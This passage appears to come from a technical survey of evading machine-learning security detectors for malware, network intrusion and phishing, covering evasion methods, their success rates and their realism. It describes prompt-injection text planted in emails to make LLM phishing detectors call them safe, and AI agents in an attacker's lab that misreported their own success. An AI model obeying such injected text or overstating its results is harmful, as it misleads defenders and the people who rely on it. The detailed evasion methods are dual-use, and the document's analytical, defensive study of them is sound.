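Malware authors disguised their programs long before antivirus products used machine learning. They compress or encrypt the code so that nobody can read it until the program runs, or rewrite it without changing what it does. This ordinary obfuscation can hide a program from signatures and human analysts as well as from learned models. In learned evasion, the attacker chooses changes for their effect on a model's score, as in the import and Gmail studies. Running an encrypted program in a test environment may reveal its code, but it won't correct a model that gives too much weight to harmless-looking text.

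TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* describes how, in 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian company Skylight Cyber evaded Cylance PROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. They found that the model relied heavily on text strings and was strongly biased towards one particular game. By appending selected strings to malicious files, they got all ten of the leading malware samples of May 2019 past the detector, and close to 90% of a larger set of 384.

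Cylance's owner, BlackBerry (2019), disputed Skylight's claim that this was a universal bypass. It said the technique defeated only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports a success rate of about 85% according to the researchers and 50% in Cylance's internal tests, and notes that an attacker would need little effort in either case. Another part of the product might still have detected files that passed the model, but even a 50% success rate is a serious weakness in the model.

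BlackBerry added controls against tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the strings Skylight had used. It also thought attackers could almost certainly still manipulate the remaining features, though it based this on experience with neural networks in other fields and knew of no public evidence about program files.

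Security researchers developed both the Cylance and Gmail bypasses. Evidence about criminals is harder to interpret. *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, published by Sophos in June 2026, describes a lab where an attacker tested malware against endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which monitor computers for malicious activity. One virtual machine ran Sophos's product, another ran CrowdStrike's, and a third had no EDR product, for comparison. The attacker used an AI coding tool and several AI agents to turn published security research into new tests. Sophos has linked the work to ransomware and data theft.

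The lab produced nearly 80 modules to test more than 70 techniques. Its AI agents reported many failures at first and almost universal success later, but Sophos found that the lab's recorded output did not necessarily support those claims. Rafe Pilling, Sophos's director of threat intelligence, says in Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* that the AI model's tendency to make things up probably explains part of the discrepancy. A person reviewed the work throughout. The malware itself contained no AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools*.

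Much of what the lab produced was ordinary obfuscation, such as layers of encryption around a malicious program. Repeatedly testing new versions against a product resembles a query attack, and may find weaknesses in a learned model even if the attacker doesn't know the product uses one. But the published findings do not show whether any version escaped detection because it misled a model. They are better evidence that AI can speed up malware testing than that criminals have adopted attacks from the research literature.

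Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 samples of malware with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them on customers' computers (*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, 2026). Most of the rest were research demonstrations, security tests or conventional malware that used the name of an AI product as bait. Seven of the 12 were versions of one ransomware program, FunkSec, which other researchers believe its makers wrote partly with a language model. Unit 42 found that AI had changed how people wrote the malware but not how it behaved when it ran, and that existing methods detected it.

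The endpoint data come only from the company's own customers and cover December 2024 to June 2025, more than a year before the report appeared. Unit 42 searched for 405 known files, so it would have missed a new variant built for a single target. It selected samples for AI in the malware or its branding, and a program altered to evade a learned detector would not qualify on that ground alone. The 12 samples are therefore weak evidence of how common such evasion is.

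Another security company, Arctic Wolf, reports that 39% of the AI-assisted samples it analysed had no detections from signature-based antivirus products when collected, although it linked only 1.4% of the samples to known targeted attacks. New code often gets past signatures, so the 39% isn't evidence of learned evasion either. Attackers have also begun to target the AI tools that help analysts examine suspicious files. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) reports that malware used against a target in Ukraine contained text intended to disrupt such a tool.

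## How network intrusion detectors are evaded

An attacker finishes a malicious file before any detector reads it, but a network flow forms as two computers exchange packets, and the attacker usually controls only one of them. The attacker can therefore choose only some of the features that a detector computes from the flow.

According to *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2020), most learned network detectors ignore packet contents, because inspecting them is slow and encryption often makes it impossible. These detectors use sizes, counts and timings instead, so they are suited to detecting attacks that involve volume or repetition, such as password guessing, scans for open devices and denial of service, in which the attacker ties up a server with traffic. They are not meant to catch an attack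 that depends on the wording of a single request.

### What an attacker can change in a flow

Attackers can delay their own packets, pad them with meaningless bytes, send extra ones or keep a connection open longer, but each of these has limits. If a delay is too long, the other computer closes the connection. Padding can only make a packet larger, so a packet can't be smaller than the attack content it carries. Protocols also limit changes. For example, a packet header must be between 20 and 60 bytes long and can grow only in steps of four bytes, as You, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLAA*. The attack may also need a certain speed, since a flood has to be fast, while a slow denial-of-service attack sends incomplete requests at a low rate.

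The victim's computer sends the replies, so an attacker can influence them indirectly, for instance by requesting a larger page, but can't set their size or timing. The exception is malware that contacts the attacker's own server, because the attacker then controls both ends of the connection.

Many of the remaining features are mathematically related. Suppose an attacker sends four packets of 100, 100, 200 and 600 bytes over two seconds, and the detector associates a mean packet size of about 700 bytes with benign traffic.

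| Feature | Original flow | Only the mean changed | Packets padded | Padded and slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total bytes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Mean packet size | 250 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Largest packet | 600 | 600 | 700 | 700 |
| Duration (seconds) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5.6 |
| Bytes per second | 500 | 500 | 1,400 | 500 |
| Packets per second | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.7 |

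A model will score the numbers in the third column, but no flow could produce them. The mean is larger than the largest packet, and four packets with a mean of 700 bytes add up to 2,800 bytes, not 1,000.

In real traffic, the attacker could pad every packet to 700 bytes, but that almost triples the bytes per second. Slowing the flow down restores the original byte rate but lowers the packets per second. All four packets are also the same size, which may look odd. Whether the flow passes depends on how the detector weighs these changes together.

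### Crossing to the benign side of a classifier

A model trained on labelled attacks classifies every flow as benign or malicious, including flows unlike any in its training data. An attacker therefore only needs to alter a malicious flow enough to put it on the benign side of the decision boundary, even if the result doesn't look like traffic an ordinary user would produce.

You and colleagues attacked classifiers by rewriting flows one packet at a time. Their software could lengthen a packet's header or content, change the delay before it and add flags (markers in the header), but it never shortened anything. After each packet, it recomputed the flow's statistics and queried the detector. The software learned by trial and error, with a reward for making the flow look more benign and a penalty for drifting from the original traffic rate. The statistics were always consistent with one another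 because they were computed from a list of packets.

The researchers tested five kinds of attack from three public data sets against six kinds of detector, two of them deep networks. On average, 92.78% of the malicious traffic that a detector had caught then evaded it. The evasion rate was lowest for slow denial-of-service attacks, at 87.4%, because padding speeds up traffic that has to stay slow.

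You et al. gave the attacker a lot of help. They assume that the attacker doesn't know which features the detector uses, but their software worked with the same flow statistics as the detector and received its probabilities after every packet. They also used rules about an attack's content and rate to judge whether it still worked, without running it. The rate of the altered password-guessing traffic differed from the original by 40% to 76% on average, so some of those attacks may have become much slower.

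An attacker who sees only the detector's verdicts can also evade it often. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) describes NetMasquerade, which trains a language-style model on benign packet sequences, then uses it to guide small edits to malicious ones. It succeeded more than 96.65% of the time on average against six detection systems in 80 scenarios, with at most ten editing steps. The attacker still needs to query the detector, and *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) criticises much of the research for assuming unlimited queries.

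### One change for many flows

An attacker could use a universal perturbation, a single set of changes that works on most flows, instead of searching for separate changes for each flow. In *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed one from a sample of 600 flows. Their detector was a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct decisions.

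The search for a perturbation starts from zero and goes through the sample of flows repeatedly. Whenever the perturbation doesn't change the detector's verdict on a flow, the software adjusts it in a direction computed from the detector's gradient, then scales it to fit a fixed size limit. Zhang and colleagues aimed to push each sample flow as far past the decision boundary as possible, so that similar flows would cross too, whereas earlier methods aimed to get each sample flow across. In a second version, they used attributions to put more of the allowed change into the features that mattered most, which helped most when the size limit was either small or large.

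The budget limits the combined size of the changes to the features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. At a budget of 0.04 the detector missed about 20% of malicious flows, and at 0.09 it missed 72%. Its accuracy at 0.09 was still 73%, because most test flows were benign.

These results come from a white-box attack on features, which Zhang and colleagues partly constrained. Their attacker could change five features (the flow's duration, and the number of packets and bytes in each direction), after which the software recalculated rates and averages and left the other features unchanged. But two of the five describe the victim's replies. The unchanged features appear to include the largest packet size, so the mean packet size could still exceed the largest, as in the table. The stated rules also allow the perturbation to lower the packet count below what the attack needs. The study shows that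 the same change to the feature values can defeat this detector across many inputs, but not that anyone can produce that change in traffic.

### Staying within what counts as normal

To evade an anomaly detector such as Kitsune, an attacker has to keep the reconstruction error below the threshold rather than get the traffic classified as benign. Odd-looking traffic that might get past a classifier would raise that error. But the detector is not trained on attacks, so it can miss one that is slow or sparse enough to resemble everyday traffic.

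Han and colleagues attacked Kitsune without seeing its scores or verdicts. They collected benign traffic from a network the attacker controlled and trained a generator to turn the features of malicious traffic into similar features that looked benign. A second program then searched for packet edits that would bring the malicious traffic's real features as close as possible to the generated ones. It kept all the original packets in order and could only change the timing and insert extra packets that the victim would ignore. The attacker could add at most half as many packets as the original attack had, and take at most five times as long.

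The table shows how much of the malicious traffic that Kitsune had originally detected got past it after these edits.

| Type of attack | Attacker knows Kitsune's features | Attacker knows none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet scanning for devices | 99.4% | 83.5% |
| Fuzzing (sending random inputs to find faults) | 98.7% | 82.7% |
| Port scan | 97.7% | 35.6% |
| Denial of service using a device-discovery protocol | 78.5% | 53.2% |
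| Password guessing | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| Distributed denial of service | 55.9% | 33.1% |

The last row shows the effect of the attacker's limits. The edits lowered Kitsune's anomaly score for the distributed attack by more than 99.99%, but the score had started so high that much of the traffic still triggered alerts. In the botnet case, random delays alone got 63% of the traffic through, so the attacker had little need for a clever search.

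Han and colleagues rebuilt the test networks from virtual machines and replayed the original and altered traffic to check that the attacks still worked. Every attack did, although the denial-of-service attacks sent less traffic per second. The botnet's scan found the same eight open devices as before.

The choice of features greatly affected how often attacks evaded detection. Kitsune computes statistics for each packet. When Han and colleagues gave its model whole-flow statistics from CICFlowMeter instead, the evasion rate for botnet traffic fell from 99.4% to 38.9%, though precision (the share of alerts that were real) also fell, from 98% to 87%. They tested six models that used flow statistics against two kinds of attack, and evasion rates ranged from 26% to 85%.

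### Altered numbers and altered traffic

An attack that works on a detector's input features can fail once those features are turned back into traffic, even when the attack is designed for that conversion. PANDA, an attack on autoencoder detectors, converts 235 packets into a greyscale image that software can turn back into packets. It alters only the part of the image that records the gaps between packets. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, found that the altered images evaded the detector while held in memory. When they saved the images as packet files and read them back, the scores returned almost to their original malicious values.

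They attribute this to rounding, since the file format stores times in whole microseconds and each packet must come after the one before. The image also represents each gap between packets as 32 binary digits. The attack shifted these digits by up to 0.5, although a real digit can only be 0 or 1.

This also affects tests of defences. Bunzel and Siwakoti built two detectors of PANDA-style manipulation. The first caught 99.7% of the altered samples, but they tested it on images in memory, which would have lost most of their advantage in evading detection on a real network. The second used the saved files and caught 98.6%, though the original detector might have flagged much of that traffic anyway.

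Comparing success rates between papers can't show the size of the gap, because the detectors, data and limits were all different. Two traffic-level attacks averaged about 93% and 97%, compared with Zhang and colleagues' 72% for features alone. In the attacks by You and colleagues, packet and header lengths grew by 14% to 75% on average, far more than a tight limit on changes would allow.

*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that many altered records were invalid because they violated the permitted range of a feature or the relations between features. Enforcing these constraints reduced the measured severity of most attacks by 52.49% to 99.84%. According to Ennaji and colleagues, Pierazzi and colleagues' formal account of attacks on real objects explains why success rates in feature space systematically overestimate achievable ones.

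Some researchers limit their claims accordingly. Nassiri (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, treats unconstrained changes to flow features as evidence only of a weakness in the model. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) changes only features that an attacker can influence, but acknowledges that its altered records may contain fractions of a packet or describe an attack that no longer works.

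Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026) state in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, a study of regularised training, that limiting the change to each feature keeps the traffic valid. The small flow record above is a counterexample, because changing the mean by even one byte contradicts the total unless something else changes too.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, Ibraheem, Sanni-Akintunde and colleagues (2026) report 99.80% accuracy for a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) and 81% for a deep network. They conclude that tree-based detectors resist attack better, but they used gradient attacks, which don't work directly on decision trees. A packet-level attack by You and colleagues got 88% to 93% of previously detected traffic past random forests.

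A robustness figure based only on features can therefore be too low or too high. It may count attacks that no real traffic could produce. It may also leave out heavy padding or long delays, which a real attacker can easily use, because they exceed a small limit on how much the features may change. Anyone relying on such a figure needs to know whether the testers produced actual packets and replayed them to see if the attack still worked.

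### Sommer and Paxson's objection

Some researchers doubted learned intrusion detection well before these attacks appeared. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so much research on anomaly detection had led to so little operational use. They argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to past examples than at recognising something new. A detector of new attacks has to assume that its training data covers everything normal, but ordinary traffic varies greatly, even within one network. Errors also have worse consequences than in most applications, and an operator who is told only that traffic is unusual still has to work out what it means.

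One response is to train the detector on the network where it will run, as Kitsune does, so that no model has to be moved between networks. Kitsune still needs a threshold that suits the site, and Bunzel and Siwakoti expect that their own threshold would need recalibrating for more varied traffic. Another response is to use detectors that adapt. Zhang and colleagues present reinforcement learning as a way to cope with changing networks, but they attacked an already trained model using a data set from 2018, so their results don't test whether such detectors adapt.

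Sommer and Paxson recommended giving a detector a narrower task, since classifying a few known attacks suits machine learning better than searching for anything unusual. But You and colleagues trained separate classifiers for each of their data sets because the features differed, so their reported accuracies of up to 98% don't show how well any of the classifiers would work on a network it had not seen.

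Sommer and Paxson worried less about evasion. They thought tailoring an attack to a learned model took too much effort and expertise to be a serious risk at most sites, since most attackers took whatever victims they could find. Han and colleagues' software weakens that argument by automating the search and working without access to the detector. But their evidence comes from recorded traffic and rebuilt test networks, and You and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their own evaluation relies heavily on data sets. The objection that a detector that performs well in such tests may not do so on a working network still stands.

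## How phishing detectors are evaded

Attackers build phishing pages themselves, so the main limit on evasion is what a reader would notice. Researchers can replay packets to check whether a network attack still works, but they need to test a phishing page on people. Yuan, Hao and colleagues complain in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) that researchers usually stop once a page has evaded the detector, without checking whether it would still fool anyone.

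### Addresses and page code

Many defences start with a blocklist of known phishing addresses. Like a list of file hashes, a blocklist misses anything new, and an attacker can register almost any web address that nobody else owns. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) note in *SpacePhish* that attackers easily evade blocklists with "squatting" sites, whose addresses resemble a brand's. A detector that reads the address as a string of characters may detect a digit 1 in place of the last letter of "paypal", but the attacker can also choose an address with no brand name in it. Many users would miss either trick. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which most users could not use the address effectively to identify a site.

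The page's code gives the attacker even more freedom, because very different code can produce the same display. *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (Miao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-studied example, Google Chrome's phishing filter. The filter extracts features from the page's address, code and text, such as whether the page contains a form, how many scripts it has and which words it uses. Like the earlier four-feature malware detector, it adds up a weight for each feature it finds. If the total exceeds 0.5, Chrome reports the page to Google for further inspection and blocks it if Google confirms it is phishing.

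In 2016 Bin Liang and colleagues published an attack on this filter. The attacker changes the features the filter relies on and hides the changes, so the browser displays exactly the same page. Seven years later, Miao's group, which included three of the 2016 researchers, found that the technique still worked.

HTML, the language of web pages, is easier to edit than a compiled program. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) gives this as a reason for adding phishing to a public evasion contest. Participants altered phishing sites to get them past a page-code detector without changing the sites' appearance. Two years later, Montaruli and colleagues published *Raze to the Ground*, an attack designed to evade page-code detectors with few queries. Yuan and colleagues cite it as an example of research that stops once the detector has failed.

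Some page-code detectors are harder to evade. Apruzzese and colleagues found that their most realistic attacks had no statistically significant effect on some of the detectors they tested. When they presented the work, they asked whether anyone in the audience had read a paper about an attack that succeeded 3% of the time. If researchers seldom publish weak attacks, published success rates make detectors look easier to evade than they are.

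### Logos and screenshots

Visual detectors look for the brand a page imitates. As Yuan, Rado and colleagues explain in *I can't recognize (yet)*, such a detector takes a screenshot and compares the logo or other elements with a reference list of well-known brands. If it finds a match, it checks whether the page is on that brand's own domain and raises an alert if not. If it finds no match, it treats the page as harmless, because otherwise it would flag many legitimate sites whose brands aren't on the list.

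The attacker can't pass the domain check, so they must alter the logo enough to prevent a match while keeping it recognisable to customers. One way is to change its colour or font. In 2023 Lee and colleagues instead trained a generator to make subtler changes, which, according to Yuan, Rado and colleagues, deceived people as well as detectors. But the participants in that study judged only how similar the logos were. Another detector could still identify the page as phishing from the rest of its content.

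Chrome's developers later added a neural network that classifies a screenshot of the page. Chrome shrinks the screenshot to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarges it and computes 19 scores, one for harmless pages and 18 for types of phishing. The network runs on the user's computer, so anyone who installs Chrome also receives the model. Miao and colleagues extracted it and converted it into a form that let them compute gradients.

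The researchers then faced a version of the inverse mapping problem, because the network reads a small image but the attacker builds a full-size page. They computed the changes on the small image, worked out a full-size screenshot that would shrink to the altered image, and built a working page that matched the screenshot. The classifier had originally detected all 135 of the real phishing pages in the test, but it missed every one after the changes. The researchers judged that ordinary users would find the changes hard to see. They also found that simple defences let the classifier detect most of the altered pages again.

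Yuan, Rado and colleagues evaded visual detectors without changing the page's final appearance. PhishIntention, a well-known detector, takes its screenshot after two seconds, while an average web page takes 7.2 seconds to load. The attacker makes the logo appear gradually, from top to bottom or from blurred to sharp, so that it is incomplete in the screenshot. With only a quarter of the logo visible, detection by PhishIntention and a similar system, Phishpedia, fell from 100% to 0%. The starting rate was 100% because the researchers altered only pages that PhishIntention had caught. PhishLLM, a newer detector, still caught 30% of the altered pages.

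In a study of 247 people, participants generally noticed something different when an element took more than three seconds to load, but they still trusted 70% of the altered pages. Slow pages are common, so a logo that loads late is a weak warning sign. The attacker needs to know only roughly when the detector takes its screenshot, and doesn't need to know anything about the model.

### Whether altered pages still deceive people

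Yuan and colleagues compared altered phishing pages with ordinary ones. They first trained a detector that analyzes page code, using 80% of a set of 30,000 pages, half of them phishing. It caught 98% of phishing pages at a false-positive rate of 4%. They then altered phishing pages in four ways and kept versions that evaded the detector. They also used real phishing pages that had evaded, or at least confused, a commercial visual detector in July 2022.

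They then showed 15 screenshots to each of 470 people in the United States. Each person saw seven legitimate pages and either eight ordinary phishing pages or eight evasive ones.

| Phishing pages shown | Share recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| With extra images at the bottom, a visible password or a new background | 50–56%, depending on the change |
| With added spelling mistakes | 85% |
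| Real pages from the commercial detector | 63% |

A statistical model that accounted for differences between participants and their familiarity with each brand gave a similar result. The odds of a correct answer were about 5.6 times as high for pages with spelling mistakes as for unaltered phishing pages, and about 1.6 times as high for the real evasive pages. The other three alterations had no significant effect on the odds.

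The size of a change is a poor predictor of whether a reader will notice it. The new background completely replaced the old one, yet only three of the 89 comments on those pages mentioned it. A few wrong letters were much more conspicuous. A limit on changed pixels, common in image research, would rule out the new background but allow the misspelling, even though the background is the better choice for an attacker.

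The result for real evasive pages is harder to interpret. These pages were not altered copies of the ordinary phishing pages, so people may have spotted them because of the evasion tricks or because their creators were careless in other ways. Participants also knew the study was about phishing, which probably made them more alert than they would be at work. On the other hand, they saw screenshots without addresses and couldn't click on anything. People who said they often visited a brand's site did slightly worse on pages imitating that brand, perhaps because familiarity made them overconfident.

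### The wording of an email

Spammers have long added "good words" to their messages and misspelled suspicious ones. In *Every Character Counts* (2025), Chiper and Ionescu tested misspelling against three neural networks that read email one character at a time. They trained and tested the networks on about 228,000 emails from public sources, each cut to 1,500 characters. Their attacker saw only the predicted class, and swapped, replaced, deleted or inserted up to 10% of the characters in a phishing email.

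The best network's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 96.0%, and the next best's from 96.6% to 96.0%. For the third network, the paper reports two measures that should be identical but differ by 18 points. The effect on phishing detection is probably larger than these drops in accuracy, because the attacker altered only phishing emails, which make up about half the collection. If the results for legitimate emails stayed the same, the best network's detection rate fell by about 3.5 points.

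Changing 10% of the characters puts an error in roughly every second word. Chiper and Ionescu didn't test whether readers would notice, but the study of web pages suggests that many would. Some changes, such as replacing a lowercase letter with a capital, are less obvious.

Training on altered emails raised the best network's accuracy on such emails to 98.6%, higher than its original accuracy on unaltered ones. Only the phishing emails in the training data had been altered, so the network may have learned to treat garbled text as a sign of phishing. That would help it catch misspelled phishing emails but not error-free ones, which anyone can now produce with a language model.

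### Language models as detectors

A large language model can also act as the detector. An operator gives it an email and a prompt, which is a written instruction asking whether the email is phishing. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test framework called LLM-PEA and applies it to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. Newer models have superseded all three, so the results show how this kind of detector can fail but not how well a current one performs.

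In the first of three kinds of attack, GPT-4o rewrote 189 phishing emails in professional business language without changing their meaning. All three models tested had caught the originals. Of the rewritten emails, GPT-4o missed 4.2%, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.7% and Grok-3 missed none. Unlike misspelling, better prose also makes an email more convincing to its reader.

Another attack, prompt injection, adds text to the email that addresses the model instead of the reader. Hasan and colleagues tried six versions, including a new instruction to call every email safe, a claim to be the model's administrator and a false statement that security systems had verified the sender. When they added these to the rewritten emails, GPT-4o missed 1.1%, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 2.9% and Grok-3 missed 1.6%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 missed fewer emails than they had without the injected text, possibly because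 the text itself looked suspicious.

In a separate test, Grok-3 missed 12.3% of 1,000 ordinary phishing emails with the new instruction injected. The paper doesn't report how many it missed without the instruction, so the injection's contribution is unclear. Its conclusion puts attack success at 10–40%, but the highest rate in its results is 12.7%, for rewriting.

Translation mainly caused false alarms. Translating the emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi raised Claude Sonnet 4's average false-positive rate from 2.4% to 24.1%, and Grok-3's from 24.1% to 43.3%. The models still caught at least eight of the nine phishing emails in every language. An organisation that receives much of its email in these languages could face far more false alarms than an English test would predict.

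Even in English, the accuracy figures are misleading. On a set of 179 emails, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 89.9%, a precision of 32.0% and a false-positive rate of 10.0%. These rates correspond to the following counts:

| | Flagged as phishing | Passed as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 9 phishing emails | 8 | 1 |
| 170 safe emails | 17 | 153 |

The model classified 161 of the 179 emails correctly, but only 8 of its 25 alerts were for actual phishing emails. A detector that passed every email would have been more accurate, at 95.0%. This is the base-rate problem again, and it is worse wherever phishing is rarer than in this test. The detection rate is also very uncertain because the test included only nine phishing emails, so one more miss would have lowered the rate by 11 points.

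A detector's precision can be much higher on a balanced test set than in settings where phishing is rare. In *Adaptive Linguistic Prompting (ALP) Enhances Phishing Webpage Detection*, Bhargude, Gonehal and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to judge web pages from their addresses, code and screenshots. They report a precision of about 92% and a detection rate of 94%, but did not test evasion. Their data contained 289 phishing sites and 311 legitimate ones. If the test had the same mix, the implied false-positive rate is about 8%, and precision would fall to about 38% if only one page in twenty were phishing.

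They also found that one extra instruction, to label an address as phishing when in doubt, raised GPT-4o's accuracy on addresses from 81% to 91%. Changing the prompt can change verdicts as much as moving a threshold would, so an auditor needs a record of the exact prompt and the model version. The model's written reasons can't replace that record, since they may not match what produced the verdict.

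### What real attackers do

Many of the attacks above need gradients, a generator or a large number of queries. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that criminals use simpler methods. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients or adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead a model). They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022, some 9,000 phishing pages scored close to the detector's decision boundary and needed manual review by experts.

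Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined 100 others for signs of evasion and found old tricks, most often an altered style for the company's name (25 pages), a blurry logo (23) or cropping (20). Some pages combined several tricks, none of which requires knowledge of machine learning.

Apruzzese and colleagues explain this by the effort involved, since an attacker will choose the easiest method that works. In CUJO AI's 2021 contest, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their own knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winner last, so the number of queries doesn't reflect the time people spent. Other parts of a product can also make an attack harder. For example, the first layers of Facebook's spam filter are meant to block large-scale attacks, including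 those that depend on many queries.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks described as real-world and finds that academics carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who would want to repeat them. For network detectors, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders have neither the gradients nor a way to query the model, and that the most practical attack is to make changes without feedback from the model.

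The phishing evidence has a gap, however, because the company's sample contained pages near the decision boundary. An attacker who optimised a page would try to push its score far into the harmless range, where nobody would review it. Subtle pixel changes would also be hard to spot by eye. The researchers had to infer the attackers' intentions from the results, and they concede at the end of their presentation that they can't yet prove their claim.

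The argument that these attacks take too much effort also depends on conditions that can change. Anyone can extract Chrome's image classifier, and Google published the weights of the file-type model that Gmail used, so some attackers no longer have to guess how a detector works. Published attack code and AI coding tools reduce the skill required. Nasr and colleagues suggest that random changes could drive much the same search as gradients, so evidence that attackers don't compute gradients doesn't show that they aren't searching.

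But more accessible tools also make simple tricks easier. An attacker who can get past a detector by delaying a logo for a few seconds has little reason to extract its model, however easy that becomes. Anyone testing a phishing detector should therefore start with blurred and delayed logos, new addresses and rewritten text, and show the altered examples to people as well as to the detector. Gradient attacks deserve most attention where the model is public or runs on the user's own computer.

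## Why an audit needs reasons as well as verdicts

Tests with blurred logos or rewritten emails show an auditor which inputs a detector gets wrong, but not how it gets the others right. It may be relying on features that have nothing to do with an attack. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, found that several published network models with nearly perfect scores did this.

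### What Trustee found inside accurate models

Jacobs and colleagues built Trustee, a tool that imitates a trained model with a decision tree, a series of yes/no tests that a person can read. Trustee needs only the model's verdicts. It fits trees to the verdicts on a sample of data, keeps the tree that copies the model best, and cuts it back to the few branches that handle most inputs. Different samples produce different trees, so Trustee repeats the process and selects the tree that agrees most often with the others. Attributions explain one verdict at a time, so they would cover only the verdicts that someone chose to examine.

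One of the models was a neural network that classified encrypted traffic as virtual private network (VPN) or non-VPN from the first 784 bytes of each recorded session. Its developers had reported precision and detection rates of at least 99.9%. Trustee reduced the network to a decision tree with three tests, each on a single byte, and the tree gave the same verdict as the network on every test case.

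The network had learned to use those three bytes, which contained no information about VPNs, to tell two recording formats apart. All the recordings of ordinary traffic began with an Ethernet header, but about 90% of the VPN recordings did not, so the same byte position held different things in the two groups. Byte 49, for example, was the protocol number in most VPN recordings and part of a network card's address in recordings with the header.

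Jacobs and colleagues checked this by overwriting bytes in the test data. The table gives the network's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate (1 is perfect).

| Bytes overwritten | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Overwriting the three bytes in the tree made no difference, because the network used other shortcuts in the headers. Its performance fell to roughly chance only when the researchers overwrote the first 128 bytes. Although the tree had matched every verdict on the original data, it described only part of what the network could use. An auditor who had asked the developers to remove those three bytes would not have fixed the problem.

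The researchers then examined a random forest trained on CIC-IDS2017, the labelled data set described earlier. The data set includes Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into sending back part of its memory. The model detected every Heartbleed flow in the test data, but there were only three. The tree indicated that the model recognised them by the size of the largest packet from the victim. When the researchers removed that feature, the total time between the victim's packets separated the attacks almost as well. Both values were high because the attack software kept its connection open between messages.

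Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same software but closed each connection after the server replied. The model detected none of them. The change wasn't designed to evade detection, and a real attacker could easily make it by accident.

A third model, nPrintML, reads 4,480 features, each one bit of a packet header. It had an F1 score of 0.999 on CIC-IDS2017. Its tree relied on the time-to-live field, a counter that each router lowers as a packet passes through. In the data set, attacks came from outside the network and benign traffic from inside, so the counter indicated where a packet started. The researchers removed that field and then other prominent ones, retraining the model as they went. With only one optional header field left, the model still scored 0.990.

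On 12 hours of traffic from a university campus, nPrintML's average F1 score was 0.282. It detected 14% of the port scans and none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows. It had learned to identify a port scan by the absence of a second packet, but most scanners on the campus sent one. The campus labels came from Suricata, a rule-based detector that also makes mistakes, but these are unlikely to account for so large a drop.

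Kitsune's results against the Mirai botnet had a similar explanation. Its anomaly score depended mainly on the packet rate, which was about six times as high in the recorded attack as in the benign traffic. When Jacobs and colleagues spread the attack's packets out over time, Kitsune's scores for it fell into the benign range. This may be why random delays alone got 63% of botnet traffic past Kitsune in Han and colleagues' experiment. Jacobs and colleagues' finding concerns only this attack, and they don't conclude that Kitsune would fail on others if trained on realistic traffic.

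Trustee can prove that a model relies on a shortcut, but it can't rule shortcuts out. Someone who knows networks must still interpret the decision tree it extracts, because a very short tree may mean either that the model relies on a shortcut or that the task is easy.

### Flaws in the test data

CIC-IDS2017 had faults that a model's score would not reveal. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen traced the data set back to the recorded packets. A TCP connection ends when both computers have sent a closing packet, but CICFlowMeter, the tool that computed the features, ended the flow at the first closing packet and turned the leftover packets into separate flows. These extra flows made up 25.9% of the data set and inherited the label of the original connection.

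The labels were also unreliable. The data set's creators labelled a flow as an attack if it passed between the attacker's and victim's addresses during a stated period, whatever it contained. Many flows labelled as web attacks therefore carried no data from the attacker. One denial-of-service tool was supposed to hold connections open but sent the server an instruction to close them, so the attack didn't work.

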